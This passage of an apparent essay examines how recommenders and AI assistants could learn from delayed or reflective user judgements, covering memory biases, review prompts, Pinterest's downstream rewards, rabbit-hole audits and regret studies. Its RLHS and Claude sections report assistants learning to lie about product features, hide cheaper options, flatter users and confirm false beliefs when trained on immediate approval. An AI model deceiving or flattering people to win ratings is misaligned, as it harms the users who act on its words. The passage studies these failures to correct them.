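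Suppose our user's pleasure, on a scale from 0 to 10, is 6, then 8, then 6, for ten minutes each, and she then closes the app. The average of peak and end is 7, and her true average is about 6.7. Now suppose she instead stays for another 40 minutes of arguments at 3 and finishes with a two-minute clip at 8. The average of peak and end rises to 8, while her true average falls to about 4.7. If her memory followed the rule exactly, a platform could waste her time and still get a higher rating by showing her something she enjoys at the end.

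Her memory probably doesn't follow the peak–end rule that closely. *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of a demanding mental task, found that the average, the peak and the end each helped to predict how much effort and discomfort people remembered. The total did not, so people neglected how long the task lasted but not the general level of effort and discomfort. The evidence closest to ordinary feed use fits the rule even less well. It comes from research on whole days in three national samples, summarised in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, a study of clinic visits. The average of people's feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, best predicted how they judged the day, and they largely ignored how it ended. Most of the striking demonstrations of the peak–end rule involve ice water, childbirth or an endoscope, which are all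 much more intense than an evening of short videos.

The same clinic study cites evidence that the influence of peaks and ends weakens somewhere between three and seven weeks after an event. After that, people rely more on their general knowledge of such events than on details of the particular one. If our user were asked about the car-park clips in two months, she might only report her opinion of videos in which strangers argue. That opinion may be sound, but a platform could have asked for it directly. This is a reason to keep most delays well under three weeks, unless the outcome takes longer to arrive.

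People can also remember events as better than they were. In the 1990s, Terence Mitchell, Leigh Thompson and colleagues questioned people before, during and after holidays, and found that they tended to judge the trips more favourably afterwards than at the time. Other researchers have found that bad feelings tend to grow in memory. Which tendency prevails seems to vary with the person and their stage of life, so a platform can't correct late ratings by subtracting a fixed amount from all of them.

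The day reconstruction method deals with some of these problems. Participants divide the previous day into episodes and note when each began and ended, what they were doing and who was there, before rating how they felt in each. Going through the day in order brings back details, and the recorded times let researchers weight each feeling by its length. An app could do much of the dividing from its log, showing our user Monday evening as four blocks (ten minutes of cooking, forty of arguments and so on) and asking about each. Duration neglect would matter less, because she would no longer have to estimate the lengths. But she'd still be relying on memory for the feelings, and few people would complete such a review more than occasionally.

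### Whether the memory or the moment should count

These biases matter only if memory can be wrong about value. One could argue that a clip was good if it left a good memory, because the car-park session is over and all that remains of it is what she remembers, which will also guide what she does next.

The cold-water experiment is hard to reconcile with that. Many of the participants who chose the longer trial would presumably have changed their minds if someone had told them plainly that it was the short trial with more pain added. Their choice did not reflect a considered preference for an extra half-minute of pain. If a person would drop a judgement on learning a simple fact about her own experience, that judgement is a poor guide to what she endorses.

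Adding up momentary pleasure instead would give a report on a famine a bad score, however glad the reader was to have read it. How she felt, and for how long, is part of how the choice turned out, so she should have that information when she judges it, but she decides how much it counts. This is another reason to show her the times. For a joke or a song, where nearly all the value lies in the moment, an immediate rating may be better evidence than one based on a vague memory a week later. The later rating is worth collecting for items that have consequences and for those that people consume on impulse.

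### Wording, crowded scales and missing answers

Small changes to a survey question can change what it measures. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants at a workshop had often found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and whether it would make people angry, and between asking whether you like a post and whether it is good for the world. Platforms also test wordings to see which agree with their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees say the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched other measures of misinformation. That may be a reasonable way to find bad posts, but it does not show what users would endorse. A company that tries enough questions can also find an innocuous one that supports what it already wanted to do.

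Ratings bunch at 4 and 5 partly because "worth your time" is a low bar that fairly good and excellent videos both clear. YouTube responded by making four of the five answers in one of its surveys favourable: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". This separates good videos from excellent ones, but it groups a dull video with one the viewer bitterly regrets. A platform could also ask a viewer which of two videos she is more glad to have watched, so that she has to choose even if she gives everything full marks. The question would need a "neither" option, since she may regret both.

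People who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose users endorse 60% of the sampled sessions and regret the rest, but answer 10% of questions about sessions they endorse and only 5% about ones they regret. The platform will then see 75% approval. Weighting the answers by age or country won't fix this, because within each group, users who regret a session are still less likely to reply. A more reliable check is to pay a small random sample enough that nearly all of them answer, then compare their ratings with those from everyone else.

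*Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows how much asking for reviews can change the reviews people give. In October 2019 the video-game store Steam began asking players for a review, which is a recommendation for or against the game with optional text. Steam does not publish when it asks, but the researchers inferred that it first asks after three hours of play. They compared reviews written just before and just after that point, using a data set of 21.6 million reviews of 315 games.

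After the launch, there were 4.25 times as many reviews just above three hours of play as just below, whereas the numbers had been about equal before. Chen and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the added reviews were positive, compared with 86% of those just below the threshold. The reviews above it were also shorter, and their writers owned fewer games and were more likely to go on playing. Someone who hated a game had probably stopped before the question appeared. A survey at the start of the next session would have the same fault, because it would reach only those who came back.

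The higher scores also changed less when opinion of a game changed. Chen and colleagues tracked opinion using reviews from the first two hours of play, before the prompt could appear. Before the launch, when the positive share of these reviews moved by 10 points in a month, the positive share just above three hours moved by about 7.3 points. After the launch, it moved by 1.8. Just below three hours, the movement shrank much less, from 8.1 points to 6.4.

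Part of the cause is arithmetic. If R is the share of positive reviews, a small change in the logarithm of the ratio of praise to complaints moves R by R(1 − R) times that change. Across all the reviews, R rose from 81% to 91.4%, so R(1 − R) fell from 0.154 to 0.079, and the same shift in opinion moved the score about half as far. The prompted reviewers also seem to have reacted less to changes in the games.

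These results don't mean that Steam should have stopped asking for reviews. Because there were so many more reviews, the stream above the threshold lost little or none of its ability to reveal a change, compared with the stream below. But labels with fixed boundaries, such as "Very Positive", became much worse at revealing changes. Complaints remained informative. Before the launch, the overall score fell by 1.0 points when developers publicly acknowledged a failure such as an outage; after the launch, it fell by 2.9. A platform that collects retrospective ratings should therefore probably watch for an increase in low ratings rather than a fall in the average, and reset its thresholds whenever it changes whom it asks.

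Steam reviews are public and mostly cover products that people have paid for, so the exact figures won't carry over to private questions about videos. Earlier research that Chen and colleagues summarise also found better results from asking for reviews. Unpaid email requests made ratings less extreme, and requests brought in customers with moderate experiences who would otherwise have stayed silent. Asking users at random is probably better than waiting for volunteers, as long as the requests also reach people who have stopped using the product.

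### Simulating the outcome for an assistant

Developers of assistants face the longest delays, because it often takes weeks to find out whether advice was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the advice's outcome and showing it to the rater before asking for a rating. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation.

They start from what a rater does when she judges advice on the spot. She has to predict how things will go, and her prediction depends on what the assistant has just told her. Let z be her state of mind after the conversation, s the relevant facts (whether a television has the resolution she needs, for example), and U(s, z) the value she can expect if the facts are s and she acts as someone in state z would. Then

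foresight value = sum over s of b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = sum over s of P(s) × U(s, z)

Here b(s | z) is the probability she assigns to the facts after the conversation, and P(s) is the probability a simulator assigns to them without access to the conversation. In both formulas, the assistant's words affect what she does. In the foresight value alone, they also affect how well she expects it to turn out, so an assistant rewarded for foresight value can gain by making her too optimistic.

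Suppose a shopper is considering one television, and it lacks the 8K resolution she insists on. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and leaving the shop 0. If the assistant lies, she is 95% sure the set is suitable and buys it, so the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If it tells the truth, she leaves, for a value of 0, so training on her immediate ratings rewards the lie. Now suppose a simulator with no access to the conversation gives an 80% chance that the set is unsuitable. The lie is then worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is less than the 0 for telling the truth, so honesty is rewarded. The simulator is wrong one time in five, but nothing the assistant tells the shopper can influence its result.

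A simulator can still be too inaccurate to help. If it gave only a 40% chance that the set was unsuitable, the lie would score 0.2 and again beat the truth. Consistent errors are also more dangerous than random ones. If a simulator always overrates one brand, an assistant trained on its outcomes will learn to recommend that brand, without having to deceive anyone about the facts. Training can therefore still reward the assistant for exploiting the simulator's mistakes, even though the simulator's independence removes the reward for misleading the rater.

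Liang and colleagues also prove that showing the rater more of the future brings her choices closer to those of someone who saw all of it. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the value of a step varies within a range D, then stopping after N steps misjudges the difference between two options by at most

D × γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and D = 1, this is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that the rater adds up what she has seen correctly, apart from random error. The experiments on memory suggest she would not, at least if she lived through the 50 steps rather than read a summary.

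#### The shopping, restaurant and course tasks

The researchers tested the method on assistants that help a customer choose among three products, three restaurants or three online courses. Each option has a price and eight features, such as a television's refresh rate, a restaurant's vegan dishes or a course's certificate. The description may list a feature as present, list it as absent, or omit it. The assistant sees all the descriptions, but the customer has to ask about them. She has one requirement, and in some versions she also wants the lowest price.

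A score that the assistant never sees measures how well she did:

- 0 if she buys nothing
- −1 if what she buys fails her requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid

In one example, a customer needs an 8K television. Set A costs $1,860 and set C costs $1,438, and both are 8K. Set B costs $1,010, but its description doesn't give the resolution. Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. The assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B was 8K and the cheapest, and she bought it, which scores −1. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended C.

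A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers in training. It compared conversations in two shops and rated one service above the other, and the researchers used 10,000 such comparisons for each task. In the standard version it judged on the conversation alone, while in the "partial hindsight" version it first saw whether the item it had bought met the requirement. The table gives the shopping results for one assistant, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1.

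| Training signal | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell below zero, so these customers would have been better off leaving. A second training method, which learns directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model, lowered utility somewhat less, to −0.51. In the restaurant and course tasks, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback improved utility.

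The last row supports the argument about independence, since a small and less accurate simulator did nearly as well as a large one. But 0.18 is not much better than the zero a customer gets by buying nothing. The more honest assistant also had considerably lower satisfaction. On a five-point scale, its rating would be about 3.8, compared with 4.9 for the other assistant, so a company that compared them by immediate ratings would wrongly launch the less honest one.

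Partial hindsight and real delayed ratings share a weakness. People can rate only what happened to them, so their ratings may never penalize an assistant for concealing a better option. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 one was suitable. She bought it, found that the racks adjusted, and saw no reason to complain, although she had overpaid by $180.

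Training on immediate feedback also hurt performance outside shopping. After training with it on only the shopping task, a second assistant, Llama-3-8B, did worse than before on all three parts of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell when a text contains invented facts. The version trained with hindsight did slightly better than the original on all three. In question answering, for example, the scores were 0.57 before training, 0.50 after immediate feedback and 0.58 after hindsight.

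#### The study with people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to one of the two versions of Llama-3-8B, in one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants could ask about the feature they needed or the price, and received answers the assistant had written beforehand. They decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which gave the regret rate.

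| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people could hardly tell the two assistants apart. Afterwards, their ratings of the assistant trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point. People's immediate ratings of the assistant trained with hindsight were a fair guide to how well they had actually done, but the researchers found no significant relationship for the assistant trained on immediate feedback, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

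The study shows that learning the outcome changes ratings, but it doesn't test a real delay. The median participant finished in just under five minutes, and nobody took home a television or spent their own money. Participants had no time to forget the conversation, everyone who finished gave both ratings, and the researchers revealed the outcome as a single fact. No single fact shows whether advice about leaving a job was good. The results appear over years, mixed with everything else that happens, and the person may want different things by then.

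It is also unclear how well simulated customers represent real ones. In a separate check with ten scenarios and 30 people for each, the model's preferred shop matched the majority's choice every time. But a simulator that was right only 80% of the time would still match all ten about once in nine attempts. The scenarios were also simple, with one clear requirement. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that what real users say contains information that language models miss. If so, simulated ratings will be least reliable when users know something about their own lives that they never typed.

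### Approval and regret in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a gap between Claude users' approval and their later judgement. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Examples include an assistant supporting a user's belief that his family is spying on him, calling a partner "toxic", and writing every message a user sends in a romantic relationship.

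Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate and severe cases together were much more frequent on some subjects, reaching about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential, of any of the three kinds, received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Training an assistant on these ratings alone would push it somewhat toward flattering users and taking over their decisions, as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for excessive flattery illustrated.

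A small number of conversations showed signs that harm had already happened. In some of them, users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them to partners, relatives or former partners, and came back with remarks like "I regretted it instantly" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These conversations received far fewer thumbs-up than average. Asking users a few days later would probably have revealed many more such cases, because most people who regret a message have no reason to return to the same chat and say so.

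Others had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of these users still held the belief, and their conversations received more thumbs-up than average. Asking for the rating a week later would not help here, because a retrospective rating reflects outcomes only when the user can recognise them. A man who still believes a week later that his colleagues are following him will give a good rating to the assistant that confirmed it.

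There is less evidence for regret than for the thumbs-up result. Sharma and colleagues found signs of regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in only 0.018% of conversations, and their summary of the regretted messages covers about 50. They also used expressions of regret to identify these cases, so the low ratings are unsurprising. They could see only one conversation at a time, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less compliant answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

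Anthropic's training signal seems to favour disempowering answers less than users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such answers, the researchers had a standard reward model pick the best of up to 32 replies. Picking from more replies didn't much change the share of disempowering ones. The reward model was trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which probably explains why it didn't favour these answers as users apparently did, though it didn't discourage them either. Sharma and colleagues recommend training on users' long-term outcomes, and suggest that assistants check in with people occasionally.

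### Training on what happens next

Some developers have begun to use evidence that arrives after an answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training on the user's next message. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a longer answer, and complains. The method compares how likely the model was to write each word of its answer with how likely it would have been if it had already seen the complaint. Training then lowers the probability of words that the complaint makes less likely. This requires no survey, because users already complain and correct the model. But the evidence comes from within the conversation, so it can reveal that the model misread an instruction, but not that the user later lost a deposit by following its advice.

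*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) deals with much longer delays, in simulated small businesses where a decision about stock may drive customers away weeks later. For training, the researchers replay a business up to one morning between day 60 and day 85, then let it continue in four different ways. All four have the same past and the same chance events afterwards, so any difference in the results comes from the decisions. The dishwasher customer had no such comparison, which is why she never learned that she had overpaid. Developers can't replay a real user's month with a different letter to the landlord, but they could give different drafts to randomly chosen users and ask each group weeks later whether the deposit came back.

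## Where one item leads: tracking rabbit holes

The ratings described so far mostly concern one item or one conversation. But an item also affects what the user sees next, because she follows a link from it or the recommender responds to her interest with more of the same. The first car-park argument our user watched may have been funny, and she might rate it well on Thursday, but it began forty minutes that she called a waste. A recommender that scores each clip separately would not lower that clip's score because of what followed, which is why Forethought includes rabbit holes among the inputs to its preference model.

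### Scoring a chain

A developer first has to divide the log into sessions and chains. A session can be any run of activity that ends with a long enough pause, say half an hour. Chains, in which one item leads to the next, are harder to find. On Pinterest, opening an image (a "pin") leads to related pins, so each click links one item to the next. But a short-video feed plays another clip whether or not it is related to the last. There a developer could link two clips if they share a topic, or if the recommender's records show that watching the first made the second a candidate, though neither rule is clearly right.

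Each item then needs a value for how far the user endorses it, say from −1 to 1, where 0 means she is neither glad nor sorry. A few values come from her ratings and the rest from a model's predictions. Random errors in the predictions partly cancel along a chain, but shared errors add up. For example, a model that overrates every car-park clip by 0.1 will overrate a chain of six by 0.6. Asking her about the forty minutes as a whole avoids adding up these errors. It can also capture value that no single item has, as when three lessons together teach her to fillet a fish. Memory biases could still distort her answer, as they can any later judgement.

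The last two steps are to credit the first item with what followed and to subtract what the user would otherwise have done:

net value = (e₀ − a) + γ(e₁ − a) + γ²(e₂ − a) + …

Here e₀ is her endorsement of the item itself, e₁ and e₂ are her endorsements of the next items in the chain, and a is the value of whatever else she would have done in the time one item takes. The discount γ, at most 1, gives less credit for items further down the chain.

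Suppose clip A is a slightly dull introduction to knife skills that leads to three good cooking lessons, and clip B is a funny argument that leads to five tedious ones. With γ = 1 and an alternative worth 0.3 per item, the sums are as follows.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| The clip itself | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Later items | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 5 × −0.3 = −1.5 |
| Chain total | 2.6 | −0.9 |
| Alternative use of the time | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 |
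| Net value | 1.4 | −2.7 |

B beats A by 0.6 to 0.2 when the items are scored separately, but A is well ahead when they are scored by their chains. Subtracting the value of the alternative widens A's lead because B's chain takes up more of her evening. The choice of discount hardly matters here, since A stays ahead unless each step counts for less than about 27% of the one before. If the items differed much in length, the developer would have to value the alternative by the minute.

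### Downstream rewards at Pinterest

Pinterest already ranks pins partly by what follows them. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe how the company gives a pin credit for what a user does after opening it:

reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is the weight of her action at that step. Saving, downloading or taking a screenshot of a later pin has a positive weight, but just opening one has a weight of zero. If all the positive weights are 1 and γ is 0.9, a pin that leads straight to a save, and to a download two steps after that, gets a reward of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. A model learns to predict this reward for each candidate, and the prediction is added to the ranking sum as another weighted term.

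To choose which actions to reward, the researchers looked at people who had used Pinterest on at most one day a week for two weeks, and asked what distinguished the 4% or so who then used it on at least three days a week for the next two. People who saved pins and explored related ones were more likely to be in this group, whether or not the researchers adjusted for how many pins each person had seen and for their recent habits. People who looked at many topics were more likely to be in it before those adjustments, but less likely after them.

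In live experiments lasting three to four weeks, rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36%, and the number of weekly users by about 0.1%. Pinterest also added a penalty for pins that people open and abandon almost at once. It first used a one-second cutoff for everyone, which harmed retention among users outside its core group. A half-second cutoff for those users fixed this.

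This work aims to increase return visits, not endorsement. Wang and colleagues justify rewarding deeper sessions partly by showing that people return a median of about 2.7 hours sooner after sessions longer than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and keen users would probably both stay longer and return sooner. Content that is hard to stop watching also lengthens sessions. A save is better evidence of value than a minute of watching, but nobody asked these users whether they were glad they had gone down the rabbit hole.

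The rewards for later actions also can't fall below zero. The five tedious clips that followed clip B would count as 0 instead of −1.5, and the penalty wouldn't apply to them either, because our user watched the arguments to the end. A developer who cared about endorsement could keep most of the method and replace the weights with predicted endorsement minus the value of the alternative. Different definitions can be tested quickly if, like Pinterest's engineers, developers store each user's day as an ordered list of events and compute the rewards only when they train a model. This change cut Pinterest's time from idea to experiment from about three weeks to two days.

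### Whether the item caused what followed

These sums credit an item with everything that came after it, though the user might have gone there anyway. Our user may have been so tired on Monday that she would have ended up watching arguments whichever clip came first. Let s be the chance that she would have watched the same later items without the opening clip, and suppose that otherwise she would have done her alternative. The clip then deserves only a share 1 − s of what followed:

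value of showing A = −0.1 + 1.5(1 − s)

value of showing B = 0.3 − 3(1 − s)

With s = 0, the values are the 1.4 and −2.7 in the table. With s = 0.8 they shrink to 0.2 and −0.3, and with s = 1 they are −0.1 and 0.3, so B is the better clip again. If s is the same for both clips, A stays ahead until s reaches about 0.91. The ranking in this example therefore holds even with considerable doubt about cause, though the values themselves change a lot. The ranking is less reliable if s differs between the clips. For example, s would be higher for A if only keen cooks sit through it and they would have found the lessons anyway.

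A platform can estimate the effect directly by taking users for whom A narrowly qualifies, showing it to a random half, and comparing how the rest of the session goes in each group. The results are noisy, so the test needs many users. If the net value of a session varies between users with a standard deviation of 5, and showing A adds 0.5 on average, the test needs about 1,600 users in each group by a standard rule of thumb. That is feasible with predicted values. If the platform uses real ratings and only one user in twenty gives them, it needs 32,000 users per group for one clip, so in practice it would have to test clips of the same kind together.

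Outsiders can't run such experiments on a platform's users, but they can simulate those users. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) did this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using the browsing records of real Americans. For each person, they set up four automated accounts that all watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations: one always played the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picked from the sidebar at random, and one picked from the homepage at random. Because all four accounts started with the same viewing history, later differences between them came from how their next videos were chosen.

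The researchers ran this for 125 viewing histories, most of them from people who watched far-right channels. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real person had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest partisan viewers. The same was true even after short bursts of far-right viewing. The gap did not change noticeably as the accounts followed more recommendations.

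This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommendations alone were pulling such viewers further right in early 2023. It doesn't fully establish what they would have watched without a recommender, because earlier recommendations had partly shaped their real viewing histories. The study also covered only desktop viewing and gave every video from a channel the same political score.

### Why audits of rabbit holes disagree

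*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) reviews other audits, which have reached different conclusions. Early work on YouTube found that following chains of recommendations led to more extreme content, while more recent work found that it led towards the mainstream. A large study of YouTube's short videos about Taiwan's presidential election and the South China Sea found a rapid shift to entertainment. Studies around the 2024 American election differ even on the political direction of the shift. One found that new accounts saw more right-leaning content, while established accounts saw more content that matched their existing leanings. Another found that TikTok pushed accounts to the right even when they had started with left-leaning videos.

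Some of the disagreement probably reflects real changes in the recommender. YouTube altered its algorithm in 2019 and claimed that this cut watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%, and nobody can rerun an audit on the old version. Some of the disagreement also comes from differences in method. An account that accepts every suggestion shows where the recommender leads, but not whether a real person would have gone further without it. Studies that use real people's viewing records can see what they watched, but not which recommendations they ignored.

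The topic matters too, as Pecher and colleagues found with 68 simulated TikTok users. A language model decided which videos matched each account's interests, and the account watched those in full, liked them and bookmarked them. In one group, the accounts began with videos on a single divisive topic but also watched any cooking videos they came across. Over 15 days, the eight accounts that started with climate change were shown only 6 more videos on it, compared with 126 for vaccines, 735 for the flat-earth theory and 5,117 for American politics. Cooking videos gradually outnumbered those on the first three topics, but never those on politics.

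Four other accounts watched both sides of American politics equally. TikTok showed them mostly videos opposed to the right, the reverse of what the 2024 studies had found. The researchers suggest that news events at the time may explain this. Real users may see weaker effects, because all the accounts were new, all appeared to be in the United States, and few people like and bookmark everything that interests them.

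How easily someone can get out of a rabbit hole also matters. When Hosseinmardi and colleagues had accounts switch from far-right to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from YouTube's sidebar within about 30 videos, though a few stayed on the homepage for at least 90. On TikTok, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) cites users' complaints that pressing "Not Interested" doesn't stop similar videos from appearing. The European Union's investigation of TikTok also covers the "rabbit hole effect" of the app's recommender, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*.

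For a preference model, the larger limitation is that nearly all of these audits measure political content, which doesn't show whether viewers would endorse what they watched. Someone could endorse an evening of partisan videos but regret one spent on cooking clips. Bots can identify which items tend to follow which, and a platform could combine those sequences with predictions of what users would endorse, but the data on endorsement has to come from people.

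### What makes people regret a session

In *Before You Scroll Again*, 21 people let an app log their phone use for seven days. After using social media, they rated how much they regretted the session on a seven-point scale and reported how the time they had spent compared with what they had intended. This gave 1,445 usable sessions. About 80% of the variation in regret was between sessions of the same person, so regret depended mostly on the session rather than the person.

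The gap between intended and actual use predicted regret better than duration did. In separate regressions, the coefficient was 0.76 for the gap and 0.36 for duration. In a regression that included both, the coefficient for duration fell to 0.18, while the coefficient for the gap fell only to 0.72. People seem to regret long sessions mainly when they stay longer than they intended. However, participants reported both the gap and their regret at the same time, and someone who already feels bad about a session may be more likely to say it went on too long.

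There is some support for subtracting the value of what the person would otherwise have done. People regretted sessions between midnight and ten in the morning about 0.3 points more than other sessions, even after the researchers adjusted for length, presumably because many of those sessions cut into their sleep. They also regretted sessions straight after using a work app slightly more, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

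Earlier studies that the paper summarises suggest looking for the point where purposeful use becomes mindless. Lukoff and colleagues studied 86,402 sessions of app use and found that whether a person opened the app for a purpose or out of habit predicted how meaningful and how problematic the session felt, while duration predicted neither. Cho and colleagues found that most regretted sessions begin with a worthwhile intention that partly gives way to mindless use. People rarely regretted messaging or posting, but often regretted scrolling and following recommendations. Guo and colleagues analysed more than 34,000 screenshots and found that about 60% of sessions drifted from their original purpose. One participant in the 2026 study described opening an app to look something up and getting caught by the short videos on its first screen.

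A single score for a whole session would therefore hide a lot. On Monday, our user came for a recipe but also saw arguments she hadn't come for, so a developer would do better to start a new chain where the first purpose ends. The 2026 study couldn't do this because it recorded no content. It also ended a session whenever someone switched apps, so stopping to answer a message halfway down a rabbit hole would split one session into two.

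The researchers also tried to predict regret before a session began, using phone logs and a cheap smartwatch. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen regretted session higher than a randomly chosen other one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. For people already in the training data, AUC averaged 0.74. The watch added almost nothing, since phone logs alone gave 0.73. For new people, AUC was about 0.55. Even the 0.74 may be too high, because the researchers split each person's sessions at random, so the model could use later sessions to predict earlier ones. Measured person by person, AUC reached 0.70 for only 5 of the 19 people with usable watch data.

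The participants were mostly undergraduates, with an average age of 22, and one of them supplied 17% of the sessions. The exact numbers may not carry over to other people, but the finding that overrunning matters more than length agrees with the larger studies before it.

### Suggesting a stop

Scoring chains also gives a rule for when to suggest that a user stop. Stopping scores zero because the formula already subtracts the value of the alternative, so the feed suggests doing something else when every chain scores below zero. At nine in the evening, clip A's chain scores 1.4 and our user should see it. By ten, when she wants to be in bed, the alternative might be worth 0.7 per item. The same chain then scores 2.6 − 4 × 0.7 = −0.2, and the feed should suggest stopping even though the lessons are just as good.

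The rule depends on accurate predictions. The 2026 study counted a session as regretted if it scored above that person's own median, and 34% of sessions did. If the model's scores for regretted and other sessions followed bell curves of equal width, then at an AUC of 0.74, a system that caught half of the regretted sessions would also interrupt about 18% of the others. Roughly four prompts in ten would be false alarms. Predictions during a session should be better, because the system can use what the user is watching and, if she said what she came for, whether she has found it.

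Existing reminders do not do anything like this. In February, Desmarais (2026) reported on the European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok in *TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law, Commission says*. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design breach Digital Services Act* describes the app's time-management tools as easy to dismiss and calls for effective screen-time breaks, including at night. Participants in *Before You Scroll Again* also said timers were easy to dismiss, and one said that a blocker could keep him scrolling just when he would have got bored. A delay before the app opens may work better. *Before You Scroll Again* cites a six-week field experiment with 280 people in which a short wait, with the option to back out, reduced how often they opened the apps by 57%.

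Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, propose learning how often each user needs a break. In their model, good recommendations make a person use the app more, but use wears down her interest, which recovers only when she rests. The equations come from ecology, where they describe predators that eat their prey faster than it can breed. If the app replaces a share p of recommendations with breaks, her rate of use settles at

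rate = k × 1/(1 − p) × [1 − (α/β) × 1/(1 − p)]

or at zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here α is how fast her habit fades by itself, β is how strongly recommendations reinforce it, and k depends on how quickly her interest wears down and recovers. The best share of breaks is 1 − 2α/β, or none if that is negative. With α/β = 0.25, half of all recommendations should be breaks, and she ends up using the app a third more than she would without any. With α/β above 0.5, breaks only reduce her use.

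In simulations based on film ratings, learned breaks raised long-term use by about 6%. A fixed rule of a break after a certain amount of use did almost as well at its best setting, but a slightly stricter version did harm. The aim is to increase use, so someone who would be better off leaving for good gets a break only if it brings her back. A preference model could use the same method of learning from small trials of different break rates, but it would need a different target.

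In a large field experiment, suggesting that users stop led them to use the platform more. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a Chinese short-video platform that had 28 celebrities record friendly reminders to go to sleep. For a week in 2022, the platform boosted these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, until each had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of those users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

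Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. When these users watched the reminder, the recommender inferred that they liked celebrities and changed their feeds accordingly. On this account the feeds then matched users' tastes better, but nobody asked users whether they were glad to be awake. The result is probably a poor guide to the effects of a plain text prompt, since a recommender couldn't learn an interest in celebrities from it. But it does suggest keeping reactions to a prompt out of the data the recommender uses to learn users' interests.

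It also suggests testing prompts for longer than a single evening. A platform could withhold a random share of the prompts and, the next day, ask users who did and didn't see one whether they were glad of how the evening ended. It could then compare what the two groups watch and endorse over the following weeks.

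## Interviews and prompts to reflect

Ratings and logs record how our user responded to things she has seen. In a reflective interview, a person or an AI helps her work out and state what she wants, which may include things that no record of past viewing contains. For example, she has mentioned her preferred bedtime only in an interview, and the feed needs this information to suggest at ten o'clock that she go to bed.

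In an interview, a user can explain her reasons. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, give the example of someone who enjoys articles about tennis, who may follow the professional game or may want a better serve. A high rating is consistent with both. An interview can also bring out goals, such as getting to bed early, and exceptions, such as wanting recipes but not ones that take all evening. The user can also ask for subjects the app has never shown her, for which it has no clicks or ratings. An assistant can use interviews too. For example, before drafting a letter to a landlord, it could ask whether the tenant cares more about the deposit or a good reference.

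### From an open question to a rubric

Suppose an AI interviews our user for ten minutes on Saturday morning. It starts by asking what she would like the app to do for her, without suggesting any answers. She says she wants to learn things, mainly about cooking.

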